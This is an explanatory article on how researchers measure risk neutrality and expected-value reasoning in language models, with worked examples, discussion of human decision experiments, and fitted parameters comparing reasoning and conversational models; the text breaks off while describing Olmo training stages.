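# Expected-value calculation and risk neutrality in reasoning models

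## Expected value, risk neutrality and how they are measured in language models

Researchers have long studied decisions under uncertainty by asking people to choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble. In recent years they have given large language models the same choice, partly because these models now advise on uncertain decisions and carry out tasks for users. Developers tune conversational models to follow instructions and chat, and they train reasoning models further to write a long chain of thought before answering. Reasoning models often treat a gamble as an arithmetic problem.

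*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100. In this illustration, the model first writes that it should maximise profit, then compares the expected values and takes the gamble, which is worth $10 on average. Now suppose that a model is asked the same question, told to reply with one letter, and picks the $5. The reply doesn't show why. The model may lean towards certainty, or it may have reproduced what people tend to say when offered such a bet. Choosing the $5 isn't clearly a mistake either, since someone who needs $5 for the bus home tonight has a good reason to take it.

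### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value (EV) of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = Σ p·x

The expected value of the gamble above is 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $0 = $10. The winnings would average $10 over a great many plays, though no single play pays that amount. Someone who chooses by expected value alone, regardless of how spread out the outcomes are, is risk-neutral.

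Risk neutrality is a more demanding attitude than it sounds. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes three bets, each with an expected value of 4.5. The first is a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a draw from a million balls, one of which wins about 5.5 million while each of the others loses 1. A risk-neutral chooser has no reason to prefer any of these bets to the others, but almost anyone else would.

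The usual way to make room for such reactions is to let the worth of an outcome differ from its amount. If u(x) stands for how much the amount x is worth to the chooser, the expected utility (EU) of a gamble is

EU = Σ p·u(x)

Suppose utility is the square root of the dollar amount. Then $100 is worth 10 units and $5 is worth about 2.24. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the sure $5 is better. Utility curvature is how fast the utility of an extra dollar falls (or rises) as the amount grows. It is commonly described with a single number, ρ, in the function u(x) = x^ρ. When ρ = 1, expected utility ranks all gambles exactly as expected value does, and when ρ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. In the $5 example, the sure amount becomes the better option once ρ falls below about 0.77, which is a fairly moderate curvature.

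Two further quantities make this measurable. The certainty equivalent (CE) is the sure amount that a chooser values as much as the gamble. For the square-root chooser it is $1, since $1 is worth 1 unit. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, here $9, or 90% of the expected value. A positive premium means risk aversion, a negative one means risk seeking, and zero means risk neutrality.

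There is a complication that matters for language models. A curved utility line is one reason to decline a gamble, and a dislike of risk as such may be another. Clatterbuck and her co-authors imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant at more than twice a meal at a dull one, and who both put the chance of getting a table there at about 50%. Nate tries his luck and Kate books the dull one. Their utilities and probabilities match, so on this telling the difference must lie in their attitude to risk. (One can object that Kate simply places extra value on reliability, which would put the difference back into her utilities. The authors discuss that approach and do not favour it.)

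Nobody has an independent measure of what a token or a dollar is worth to a model. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) say in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* that they did not try to separate this value from the model's attitude to risk. They argue that the problem is less serious when a model maximises the expected amount. A risk-averse model would do this only if each extra unit were worth more to it than the one before, by just enough to cancel its risk aversion, and there is no reason to expect that for most goods.

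### Direct answers, prompted reasoning and thinking modes

A language model can answer a question in three ways that are easy to confuse. In a direct answer, the model states its choice without writing any reasoning first. In prompted reasoning, the model writes out reasoning because the question asks for it. A built-in thinking mode is a setting that makes the model write text, called thinking tokens, before its reply, whether or not anyone asks for reasoning.

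A single line of the prompt can be the only difference between asking a model for a direct answer and asking it to reason first. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment on a two-player guessing game, uses the instruction "Reply with only the letter of your choice" in one version and "Think through your decision step by step" in another. The thinking mode is a separate setting. Users can turn it on or off in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026), a finance study, gave that model the same step-by-step prompts both ways. Prompted reasoning can therefore occur with the thinking mode on or off.

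A model told to answer briefly may still do a long calculation first. Tak and colleagues give an example in which Qwen-3-8B, with thinking mode on, had to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today and answer only "A", "B" or "Indifferent". It wrote several paragraphs about daily interest rates before its one-word reply, which on its own would look like a direct answer. This problem also affects comparisons within a single study. Mikaelson and colleagues compared "just answer" with prompted reasoning in fifteen OpenAI models, with built-in reasoning turned off. They dropped that comparison for four frontier models from different companies because several of those models cannot run without built-in reasoning.

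In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) used three prompts, which asked for an answer letter alone, the letter plus a brief sentence, or the letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so if the letter comes first, any text after it cannot have shaped the choice. They acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards.

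Comparing the same model with its thinking mode on and off shows the effect of what it writes before answering. A comparison between two different models, one with a thinking mode and one without, can't isolate that effect because the models also differ in their training.

### The sure-amount ladder

In their basic tests, Mikaelson and colleagues convert a string of letters into a certainty equivalent. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a choice game. It can choose either a sure number of tokens or a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing, which has an expected value of 10. Tokens here are points in the game. The researchers used them instead of money because mentioning money would bring in what the training text contains about how people treat it.

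The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. The model chooses 50 times at each of the eleven amounts, for 550 choices in all. The repeats are needed because a model's output is partly random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at the value used here, 1.0, the same question can produce different answers. The repeats give a share of sure choices for each amount, usually low at 5 tokens and high at 15.

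The next step is to draw a smooth S-shaped curve through the eleven shares. With s for the sure amount, the curve is

Pr(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·s))

and it passes 50% at s = −a/b. That crossing is the certainty equivalent, the point where the model takes the sure amount as often as the gamble. A model that switches between 7 and 8 tokens gets a certainty equivalent of about 7.5 and a risk premium of 25% of expected value. (For their dollar gambles the same authors subtract the other way round, so that aversion comes out as a negative number.)

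The steepness b measures how consistently a model chooses. Two models can have the same certainty equivalent even if one switches from always gambling to always taking the sure amount within a single rung and the other switches gradually over four or five. The second has more choice noise, meaning that it answers the same question differently from one time to the next. Some ladders give no usable figure. When Mikaelson and colleagues pool results across tasks, they exclude any ladder on which the share of sure choices clearly falls as the sure amount rises, and any whose crossing is at the very end of the range.

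A perfectly risk-neutral model usually will not score exactly 10, because at the rung at 10 the sure amount and the gamble have the same expected value. A risk-neutral chooser has no preference there and may break the tie in any way. The three tie-breaking habits below are equally risk-neutral.

| At the tie, the model | Sure choices at 9 | Sure choices at 10 | Sure choices at 11 | Certainty equivalent |
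|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes the sure amount | 0% | 100% | 100% | about 9.5 |
| splits evenly | 0% | 50% | 100% | about 10 |
| takes the gamble | 0% | 0% | 100% | about 10.5 |

In the top row, the switch falls between 9 and 10. The ladder has no rung between those values, so every crossing point in the gap fits the answers about equally well. The fitting procedure includes a small penalty on very steep curves, which keeps the estimate stable and leaves the crossing near the middle. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore treat 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. The 95% interval for such a clean switch runs from 9.02 to 9.98, nearly the whole gap.

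That reading is reasonable, but a slightly cautious model would give the same answers. If utility follows x^ρ, any ρ between about 0.87 and 1 puts the certainty equivalent between 9 and 10 tokens and reproduces the top row exactly without a tie. So an estimate of 9.5 on this ladder shows only that the model is risk-neutral to within one token, and the apparent 5% premium is not by itself evidence of caution. A finer ladder reduces this ambiguity. The dollar version has 41 sure amounts spaced at 2.5% of the expected value, so breaking the tie the same way would move the estimate by only about 1.25%.

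### Fitting a choice curve

A ladder built on one 50% gamble gives one number, and several quite different choosers could produce it. A model might undervalue large amounts, or it might treat a 50% chance as if it were smaller. Separating the two takes gambles with different odds and amounts, and a formula with a parameter for each possibility. The version in Ge and colleagues has three working parts. An amount x counts as x^σ, where σ is the utility curvature (the ρ of the earlier example). A probability p counts as

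w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ = 1 leaves probabilities as stated and a lower γ inflates small ones; at γ = 0.8 a 10% chance counts as roughly 14%. Each option then has a score U, built from its weighted amounts, and the chance of picking option A over option B is

Pr(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(U(A) − U(B)))

β measures decisiveness, the opposite of choice noise. The model picks either option with about equal probability when β is near zero, and always picks the one with the better score when β is very high. The fitting program tries many combinations of σ, γ and β and keeps the one whose predicted choice rates are closest to the observed rates. A risk-neutral chooser, which Ge and colleagues call *economicus* and use as a benchmark, has σ = 1, γ = 1 and β at its maximum of 1,000.

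The noise parameter is needed because noisy choices can look like caution. Suppose a chooser whose σ and γ are both exactly 1 is offered the 20-token gamble or a sure 9, with all amounts divided by 20. It gambles every time when β is 1,000, but only about 62% of the time when β is 10. Someone who looked only at that rung with β at 10 might conclude that the chooser sometimes prefers safety, even though it values the gamble the same in both cases.

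In questions that involve only losses, the parameters for loss aversion (the extra weight that a loss carries over an equal gain) and decisiveness enter the formula only as a product, so data from such questions cannot separate them. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping the loss-aversion parameter and fitting one β for gains and another for losses. They also warn that their fitted values sometimes hit the limits set for them, and they advise readers to rely on broad contrasts between models rather than exact figures. Tak and colleagues use a different weighting function for probabilities. In their simplest analysis, they treat utility and probability weighting as linear, so they estimate only how sharply choices respond to the difference in expected value and a constant bias towards or away from the gamble.

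### Preference or procedure, and whether it transfers

A model that switches at 9.5 tokens, or whose fitted σ and γ are both 1, may have risk-neutral preferences, meaning that it values every extra token equally and is indifferent to the spread of outcomes. Or it may be applying a rule, "compute each option's expected value and take the larger", because the question looks like an exercise that calls for it. Both produce the same answers on the ladder, so a closer fit to expected value cannot distinguish them.

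The other open question is whether results from ladders carry over to ordinary decisions. A ladder supplies everything the calculation needs, and the dollar version used by Mikaelson and colleagues even includes the gamble's expected value in the prompt. Someone deciding whether to change suppliers, or whether to mention a doubtful symptom to a doctor, has no stated odds and often no single quantity to maximise. Mikaelson and colleagues also caution that answers to lottery questions may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own in situations that matter for safety.

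## How a preference for risk neutrality would differ from a habit of calculating

Suppose a language model used to choose a sure $9 over a 50% chance of $20 but now takes the gamble every time. It may have acquired a risk-neutral preference, or it may be following a rule of choosing the larger expected value whenever a question gives odds and amounts. Its attitude to risk may not have changed, and its answers may only have become less noisy. Or it may be treating the question as a math exercise with one right answer.

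### What each explanation predicts

The calculation rule and the exercise reading are easy to confuse because both involve the same arithmetic. Numbers trigger the rule, whereas the exercise reading depends on the question looking like a textbook problem. For example, a man might ask whether to sell his late mother's house now or wait a year, and give his own estimate of the chance that prices will rise. The calculation rule should apply to his message as it does to any lottery. The exercise reading should weaken, as it should when a prompt states that there is no correct answer.

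Less noise can move a model's choices towards expected value or away from it, depending on the model's certainty equivalent. If the certainty equivalent for the $20 gamble is $9.80, a model with less noise will turn down a sure $9 more reliably, which brings its choices closer to expected value. If it is $7, the model will take the sure $9 more reliably and so move further from expected value.

The table gives what each explanation most naturally implies when one feature of the question changes.

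| Change to the question | Changed preference | Calculation rule | Less noise | Exercise reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a price instead of choosing | same ranking of gambles | same ranking, given room to calculate | any old lean in each format remains | expected value if the prompt seems to want a solution |
| Stakes in the millions | still neutral | still expected value | any old caution shows more clearly | expected value while the question looks like a textbook's |
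| Hours or lives instead of dollars | neutral only where each unit counts equally | no effect | old lean for each unit remains | weaker for units that textbooks avoid |
| Someone else receives the payoff | may follow that person's attitude | no effect | old lean for each recipient remains | weaker if the prompt describes a real person |
| No numbers | still indifferent to spread | rule has nothing to work on | same average lean, fewer contradictions | fades |

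A changed preference is the hardest explanation to refute. Someone can be risk-neutral about dollars and very cautious about years of life, so a difference between units is evidence against a preference only if the units measure the same thing, as dollars and cents do. A risk-neutral person who manages a nervous friend's savings may also choose cautiously out of regard for the friend's attitude to risk, which the bare calculation rule doesn't include.

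Removing the numbers from a question does not cleanly separate a preference for risk neutrality from a habit of calculating, because a model can still apply the calculation rule by making up its own odds and multiplying.

Gambles with equal expected values can also help distinguish the two, since the expected-value rule cannot rank them. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, gave 72 people pairs of such gambles. In one pair, the first lottery had a 27% chance of $1, a 64% chance of $16 and a 9% chance of $21. The second had a 43% chance of $1 and a 57% chance of $21. Both average $12.40. A chooser with a risk-neutral preference has no reason to favour either, while a cautious chooser who calculates out of habit should lean towards the first, which is less spread out, after finding that the averages are equal.

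People do badly on the response-format test. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), people chose between two bets and also put a price on each. The "P bet" offered a good chance of a modest win, the "$ bet" a poor chance of a large one. People who chose the P bet often put the higher price on the $ bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people naming a price start from the amount to win and adjust it downwards, while people choosing have no such starting point. Neither a stable preference nor a correctly applied calculation rule would produce this reversal, because each gives a single ranking of the two bets. So if a model's prices and choices agree, that alone doesn't show whether the model has a preference or is applying a rule.

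### Why small gambles cannot settle the matter

Take someone with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. This person is clearly risk-averse: going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much utility as going from $5 million to $10 million. Offer them a 50% chance of $20. The certainty equivalent c solves

ln(50,000 + c) = ½ ln(50,020) + ½ ln(50,000)

which means that 50,000 + c = √(50,020 × 50,000), and c is about $9.999. The risk premium is a tenth of a cent. Now raise the prize to $10 million. The same formula gives √(10,050,000 × 50,000) − 50,000, or only about $659,000, for a gamble with an expected value of $5 million. The premium has gone from 0.01% of expected value to about 87%, although the person and the utility function are the same.

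The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that an expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility curve is almost risk-neutral towards small enough gambles, because a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. The risk premium is roughly half the gamble's variance multiplied by a measure of curvature, which for log utility is one divided by wealth. With a variance of 100 and wealth of $50,000, the premium is about ½ × 100 / 50,000 = $0.001. Halving a gamble's payoffs halves its expected value but quarters its variance, so the premium shrinks faster than the expected value.

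Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem, published in 2000, reverses the argument. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser would refuse, at any level of wealth, a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100, and that an extra dollar never adds more utility than the one before. Count the utility of her last $100 as one unit. Since she refuses the flip, the next $110 is worth at most one unit to her. She would still refuse if she had that $110, so the $110 after it is worth at most 10/11 of a unit, and the limit shrinks by the same factor for each further $110. These limits add up to 11 units, so no prize, however large, is worth more than that to her.

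Each further $200 she loses, by contrast, lowers her utility by more than the last. The first lowers it by at least 2 units, the second by at least 2.2 and the third by at least 2.42, so losing $1,000 lowers it by at least 12.2. She must therefore refuse a coin flip that could lose her $1,000, however much she could win. Hardly anyone wants to be committed to that, so utility curvature can't easily explain a steady dislike of small bets.

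A model that chooses the option with the higher expected value in a $20 gamble acts as a sensible, risk-averse person with some savings would. Risk neutrality when millions of dollars are at stake would be surprising.

The argument depends on adding winnings to existing wealth, but a model has no bank balance, and researchers usually fit utility curves to the winnings alone. If only the winnings count, even a $20 gamble can reveal curvature. But a small amount of background wealth is enough to hide it. A log-utility chooser with only $50 values the $20 gamble at $9.16, which is indistinguishable from risk neutrality on a ladder with one-dollar steps.

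A risk-averse person can also use the calculation rule. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, a study of how to tell people's errors from their values, point out that applying one's attitude to risk may take more effort than a simple multiplication. A risk-averse person might therefore choose to maximise expected value when little is at stake. For the log-utility chooser with $50,000, this shortcut costs at most a tenth of a cent on the $20 gamble. They would have to drop it as the stakes rose, because at $10 million it would lead them to turn down a sure $4 million for the coin flip.

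### Whether a stable rule of choice is a preference

Some economists and philosophers would see no real difference between a preference for risk neutrality and a habit of calculating that produces the same choices. On this behaviourist view, saying that an agent prefers one gamble to another only describes how it chooses, so a model that takes the larger expected value at all stakes, in every unit and for every beneficiary, prefers the larger expected value. Mentalists hold that a preference is a real state of the agent that helps to produce its choices, and that different states can produce the same choices. Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend mentalism in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016). They compare preferences to the unobservable entities of other sciences, such as electrons, which physicists infer from observations but don't regard as just shorthand for them.

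In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) reserves "preferences" for the ranking of lotteries that bears on a person's welfare, and notes that some economists use the word simply for observed choice. Anyone who studies mistakes needs a narrow definition like this, because the broader one makes it hard even to describe someone who chooses against their own preference through an arithmetic error.

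If a mentalist says that a language model merely calculates, a behaviourist can reasonably ask what preference the calculation fails to express. There may be none, in which case a rule that the model follows without exception is as good a candidate as any for the model's preference.

The condition "without exception" is important, however. Suppose a model follows expected value when a question states the odds and turns cautious when it doesn't. A behaviourist cannot credit it with a general preference for risk neutrality either, since its choices depend on how much the question spells out. Both sides therefore need the same experiments, and both can use the results to predict what the model will do next. They would still disagree about a model that passed every test, because the behaviourist would have nothing more to ask, while the mentalist could still ask whether the model would keep to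 the rule after someone pointed out the losses it can lead to at high stakes.

### Calculation and risk in people

Psychologists have tested whether teaching people about expected value changes their choices. Later researchers usually cite *Effect of instruction in expected value on optimality of gambling decisions* (1969), by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and Donald Zink, as finding that it did little. A more recent pilot study, *Preliminary Acceptability and Efficacy of an Expected Value Decision-Making Training Intervention*, trained older adults. On questions about gains, they picked the option that the researchers scored as correct more often after training, both immediately and two weeks later. A person who learns which answer counts as correct may give it without liking the gamble any better, so this result is compatible with the exercise reading as well as with a changed preference.

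People can also make choices that agree with expected value without calculating it. Cokely and Kelley (2009), in *Cognitive abilities and superior decision making under risk*, gave 80 psychology students 40 hypothetical choices between a certain gain or loss and a risky one, such as $275 for sure or a 20% chance of $900. After each choice, the students reported what they remembered thinking. On average, 72% of a student's choices agreed with expected value, but only three students reported calculating or estimating it on nearly every choice. Students far more often commented that a probability was low ("First thought was wow, only 3%? Lame," one student reported about a 3% chance of $5,600) or that one amount was much bigger than the other.

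The quarter of students whose choices best fitted expected value mentioned 1.78 of these simple considerations per trial, compared with 0.94 in the bottom quarter. People might not report quick mental arithmetic, so 5% may underestimate how many calculate. Even so, agreement with expected value is weak evidence that a person has done the multiplication.

Researchers have studied the noise explanation in humans, mostly by testing whether people with higher cognitive ability like risk more or just make fewer errors. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues conclude from a review of studies that cognitive ability is associated with risk-taking in various contexts. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis, attributes the apparent link to biased tests that make errors look like preferences.

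A popular ten-row test by Charles Holt and Susan Laury shows how this can happen. In the version that Goeree and García-Pola used, each row offers a safer lottery that pays $16 or $21 and a riskier one that pays $1 or $38.50. The chance of the better prize rises from 10% in the top row to 100% in the bottom row. A risk-neutral person takes the safer lottery four times. Someone who tosses a coin at every row takes it five times on average, so they look slightly risk-averse. If able people answer less randomly, they'll seem more willing to take risks than others even if they aren't. *Greater decision-making competence is associated with greater expected-value sensitivity* (2015) fits this account. People who made fewer of the standard decision errors responded more to differences in expected value, but they did not take more risks overall.

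The formula that turns choices into a risk attitude can mislead too. In the ten-row test, 69.4% of Goeree and García-Pola's subjects made five or more safe choices, which the usual formula counts as risk aversion. In the pairs with equal averages, only 29.6% of responses fitted a utility curve that flattens throughout. Only two people responded in the same way across all six sets of lotteries, as expected utility requires. Noise must account for some of this, though the overall pattern of responses was not random. Goeree and García-Pola attribute much of the caution in the ten-row test to the assumed shape of the utility curve. Fitting a curvature to a language model's choices also requires assuming a shape.

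Oprea tested whether departures from expected value have much to do with risk. In one task, people put a dollar value on a set of 100 boxes, of which 90 held $25 and 10 were empty. Under the lottery rule, they would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, $22.50 for certain. Valuing the mirror at any other amount loses money. In the main run, 184 people valued twelve lotteries and the twelve matching mirrors.

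With lotteries, participants showed the familiar human pattern of undervaluing likely gains and overvaluing unlikely ones, and the reverse with losses. The pattern was about 97% as strong with mirrors. People who showed it more strongly with lotteries also tended to show it more strongly with mirrors (a correlation of 0.62), and only 14% showed it in lotteries alone. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a shortcut that people take when a value is laborious to work out. Cutting the 100 boxes to four made little difference, so hard sums don't seem to be the cause. Higher pay and a university sample weakened the pattern in both lotteries and mirrors.

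Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on Oprea's paper, attribute the match between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing design. Three quarters of the subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong, and the critics argue that these people produced the match. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors at or near their true worth. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the distribution is skewed, which the median doesn't show. Even among people with no wrong answers, the mean value of a mirror was off in the usual direction, and errors on mirrors still correlated with departures from expected value on lotteries. He adds that the questions were meant to train people, so an early mistake doesn't show lasting confusion. Oprea makes a good case that some people systematically misvalue riskless payments. He makes a weaker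 case that mirrors account for most of what happens with lotteries, and he says that his conclusion never required the two to match in size.

Bernheim and colleagues made a similar comparison. In their main experiment, 999 people faced choices such as a sure sum or a 50% chance of $30. The sure sum was either $1 above or $1 below the gamble's expected value, so expected value favoured the sure sum half the time. People who had to write down the odds and payments before each choice took the sure sum 74% of the time. The rate was 75% among those who wrote them down correctly and 67% among those who made an error. In riskless versions, a formula such as 0.5 × $30 replaced the gamble, but some people mistook these for lotteries. After the researchers accounted for this confusion, the preference for the "safe" option shrank sharply in the riskless tasks, while caution about real lotteries remained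 strong.

If Oprea is right, a model that moves towards expected value may be correcting an error that people make. If human caution survives a clear understanding of the problem, as the data from Bernheim and colleagues suggest, the model has moved away from something that people may want. However, their check on understanding missed about a quarter of the wrong choices in the riskless tasks, where one answer is plainly better.

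People's confidence in their choices is uncertain evidence that their caution is deliberate, because those who gamble may doubt the outcome rather than the decision. In a group that answered the questions about odds and payments only after making all its choices, each person rated their confidence in every choice from 0 to 100. Confidence was correlated with taking the safe option when that option was a sure sum (0.30), but was almost unrelated to maximising expected value (0.01). People took the safe option in 43% of the choices they rated below 50 and in 78% of the rest. Bernheim and colleagues advise against concluding from this that people who gamble suspect they are making a mistake. They asked 600 other people to explain their doubts, and a common reason was that nobody could know how the chosen option would turn out. People who had picked the gamble were especially likely to give this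 reason.

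## Reasoning models compared with conversational models

Ge and colleagues compared 20 language models with 360 people in the United States and with *economicus*, their risk-neutral benchmark. Seven of the models are frontier systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The other thirteen belong to two open families, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, and six of these are snapshots of Olmo models taken partway through training. The models and people all faced the same three pairs of options.

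| Pair | Option A | Option B | EV of A | EV of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The researchers also made a loss version of each pair. For pair 2, the options were an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. A risk-neutral chooser takes A, A and B when the amounts are gains, and the opposite option in each pair when they are losses. The researchers asked each question in both orders and with three different requests for an explanation, and ran every version ten times. Most questions gave a history of past payoffs instead of stated odds.

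### Two clusters

Ge and colleagues recorded how often each model picked a given option on each question, then correlated these shares across questions. The frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations with *economicus* of between 0.86 and 1. The correlations for the frontier conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were all below 0.5. Models in the same group mostly had correlations of about 0.9 or more with each other, even when they came from rival companies, compared with 0.6 or lower for most pairs from different groups.

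The conversational models did not choose much like people either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with *economicus*, but this figure is a poor guide to people in general because the researchers had picked pairs on which human choices tend to depart from expected value.

Reasoning models gave nearly the same answers whichever option came first. Conversational models' answers often depended on the order, and on whether the amounts were gains or losses. The order doesn't change how risky the options are, so attitudes to risk can't explain all of the difference between the groups.

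On both counts, people looked more like the reasoning models, which surprised the researchers. Their measure of consistency may partly explain the resemblance. For framing, they compared the share choosing A as a gain with the share choosing B as a loss. If 60% of people pick A for gains and 50% pick B for losses, the gap is 10 percentage points. A model that always picks A in both versions has a gap of 100 percentage points. A population that splits near the middle will therefore look consistent even if many of its members are not.

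The clusters remained when Ge and colleagues reworded the opening of the prompt for eight of the models, and when they redrew the answers 1,000 times at random from the observed choice rates. The redrawing shows that luck in sampling did not create the clusters, but because it used the same three pairs of gambles, it can't show whether other gambles would produce them.

### The fitted parameters

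These are the estimates for questions with stated odds, where σ is utility curvature, γ is probability weighting and β is decisiveness (maximum 1,000). The last column comes from a simpler fit that holds σ and γ at 1 and estimates a single β for both gains and losses.

| Chooser | σ | γ | β, gains | β, losses | β alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 | 1,000 |
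| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 | 857 | 745 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 | 14 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

DeepSeek-R1 and its conversational counterpart, DeepSeek Chat, have almost identical values of σ and γ. Apart from GPT-4.1's γ, the values in those two columns don't separate the models into groups, but those in the β columns clearly do.

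The difference in β has a large effect on choices. If the larger payoff in pair 1 is scaled to 1, the expected values are 0.33 and 0.3264, a difference of 0.0036. A risk-neutral chooser takes the better option 97% of the time with a β of 1,000, 67% of the time with a β of 200, and close to 50% of the time with a β of 27.

On the face of it, this supports the "less noise" explanation, in which DeepSeek-R1 has the same attitude to risk as DeepSeek Chat but follows it more reliably. The fitted attitude is slightly cautious and inflates small probabilities, but it still ranks all three pairs as expected value does. Less noise would therefore bring the choices closer to expected value without changing the preferences. GPT-4.1 is an exception because its fitted σ and γ favour the 34% chance of 96 over the 33% chance of 100, so less noise would move its choices further from expected value on that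 pair.

However, a low β can reflect position bias as well as noise, because the formula gives an option the same score wherever it appears in the question. A model that always picks the first option gives the same answer every time a question is asked in the same order. Across the two orders, though, it picks each option half the time, so its fitted β is near zero.

Framing causes a similar problem. The formula treats losses as the mirror image of gains, so it predicts that every preference will reverse. A model that consistently keeps the same preferences gets a very low β for losses, because β cannot go below 0.01. Ge and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as essentially random when it faces losses, but such a model could receive the same estimate.

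The direct measure of decisiveness is how lopsided a model's answers to each question are. By that measure, all the models were fairly decisive, and the two groups differed less than they did in their sensitivity to order and framing. So at least some of the gap in β probably comes from conversational models responding steadily to the wrong features of the question, which is neither choice noise nor a change in risk attitude.

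Another problem with the human β is that Ge and colleagues treat the 360 people as a single chooser, so disagreement between people counts as noise. If half of them firmly preferred the certain loss of 3,500 and the other half firmly preferred to gamble, the estimate would make them look as if they were guessing.

### How much three pairs can show about curvature

If a chooser takes the odds as stated (γ = 1), each pair has one value of σ at which the two options are equally good. For pair 1, that value solves 0.33 = 0.34 × 0.96^σ and is about 0.73. It is about 0.63 for pair 2 and about 1.24 for pair 3. Anyone with a σ between 0.73 and 1.24 therefore gives the risk-neutral answer to all three. The loss versions don't narrow this range, because the formula treats losses as the mirror image of gains.

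That range includes some clearly cautious choosers. Someone with a σ of 0.75 values a 50% chance of $20 at about $7.94, a risk premium of 21%. The ladder of sure amounts would show this caution, but in the three pairs the same chooser is indistinguishable from *economicus*.

The fitting program still returns a value of σ for GPT-5.1, but the data barely constrain it because the model nearly always chose the larger expected value. The main estimate is 0.87, which indicates mild caution. Ge and colleagues refitted the formula to simulated data to obtain a 95% interval, which ran from 1.28 to 1.35. That range indicates risk seeking and excludes the main estimate. A second version of the formula, with a separate parameter for loss aversion, gives 1.33.

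The cap on β is a likely reason for the high values. With σ and γ at 1, a β of 1,000 predicts the risk-neutral answer to pair 1 only 97% of the time. Raising σ to 1.33 and γ to 1.16 increases this to about 99% or more on all three pairs. If a model gives the risk-neutral answer every time, the program therefore gets a slightly better fit with a curved utility function, even though the model's choices are exactly risk-neutral.

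The estimate of σ for people is no more reliable. It is 0.87 in one version of the formula, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 3.59, and 0.04 in the other. The similar values of σ in the table are therefore weak evidence that reasoning models, conversational models and people share an attitude to risk. The reasoning models' choices do rule out a strong preference for certainty, because anyone who weighed the odds without distortion and had a σ below 0.63 would have taken the certain 3,500.

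### Paired open models and training snapshots

Frontier systems from the same company can differ in size, age and many other respects. The open families allow closer comparisons because each contains conversational and reasoning versions of similar models. These are the estimates with stated odds.

| Model | σ | γ | β, gains | β, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.75 | 57 | 0.01 |
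| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.94 | 0.85 | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.87 | 0.81 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.88 | 0.81 | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

β is much higher in the second model of each pair. Olmo's σ appears to jump from caution to risk seeking, but the Think model's values are the ones that the cap on β would favour in any model that always takes the larger expected value.

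Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference between the groups. The Qwen2.5 pair fits that description best, since one of the models specializes in mathematics. The Thinking and Think models are general reasoning models trained to write at length before answering. The comparison can't show whether training in mathematics or training to write at length matters more.

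The Olmo snapshots let researchers examine the models at different points in training. After pretraining, the developers put each model through three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for answers that a program can check.

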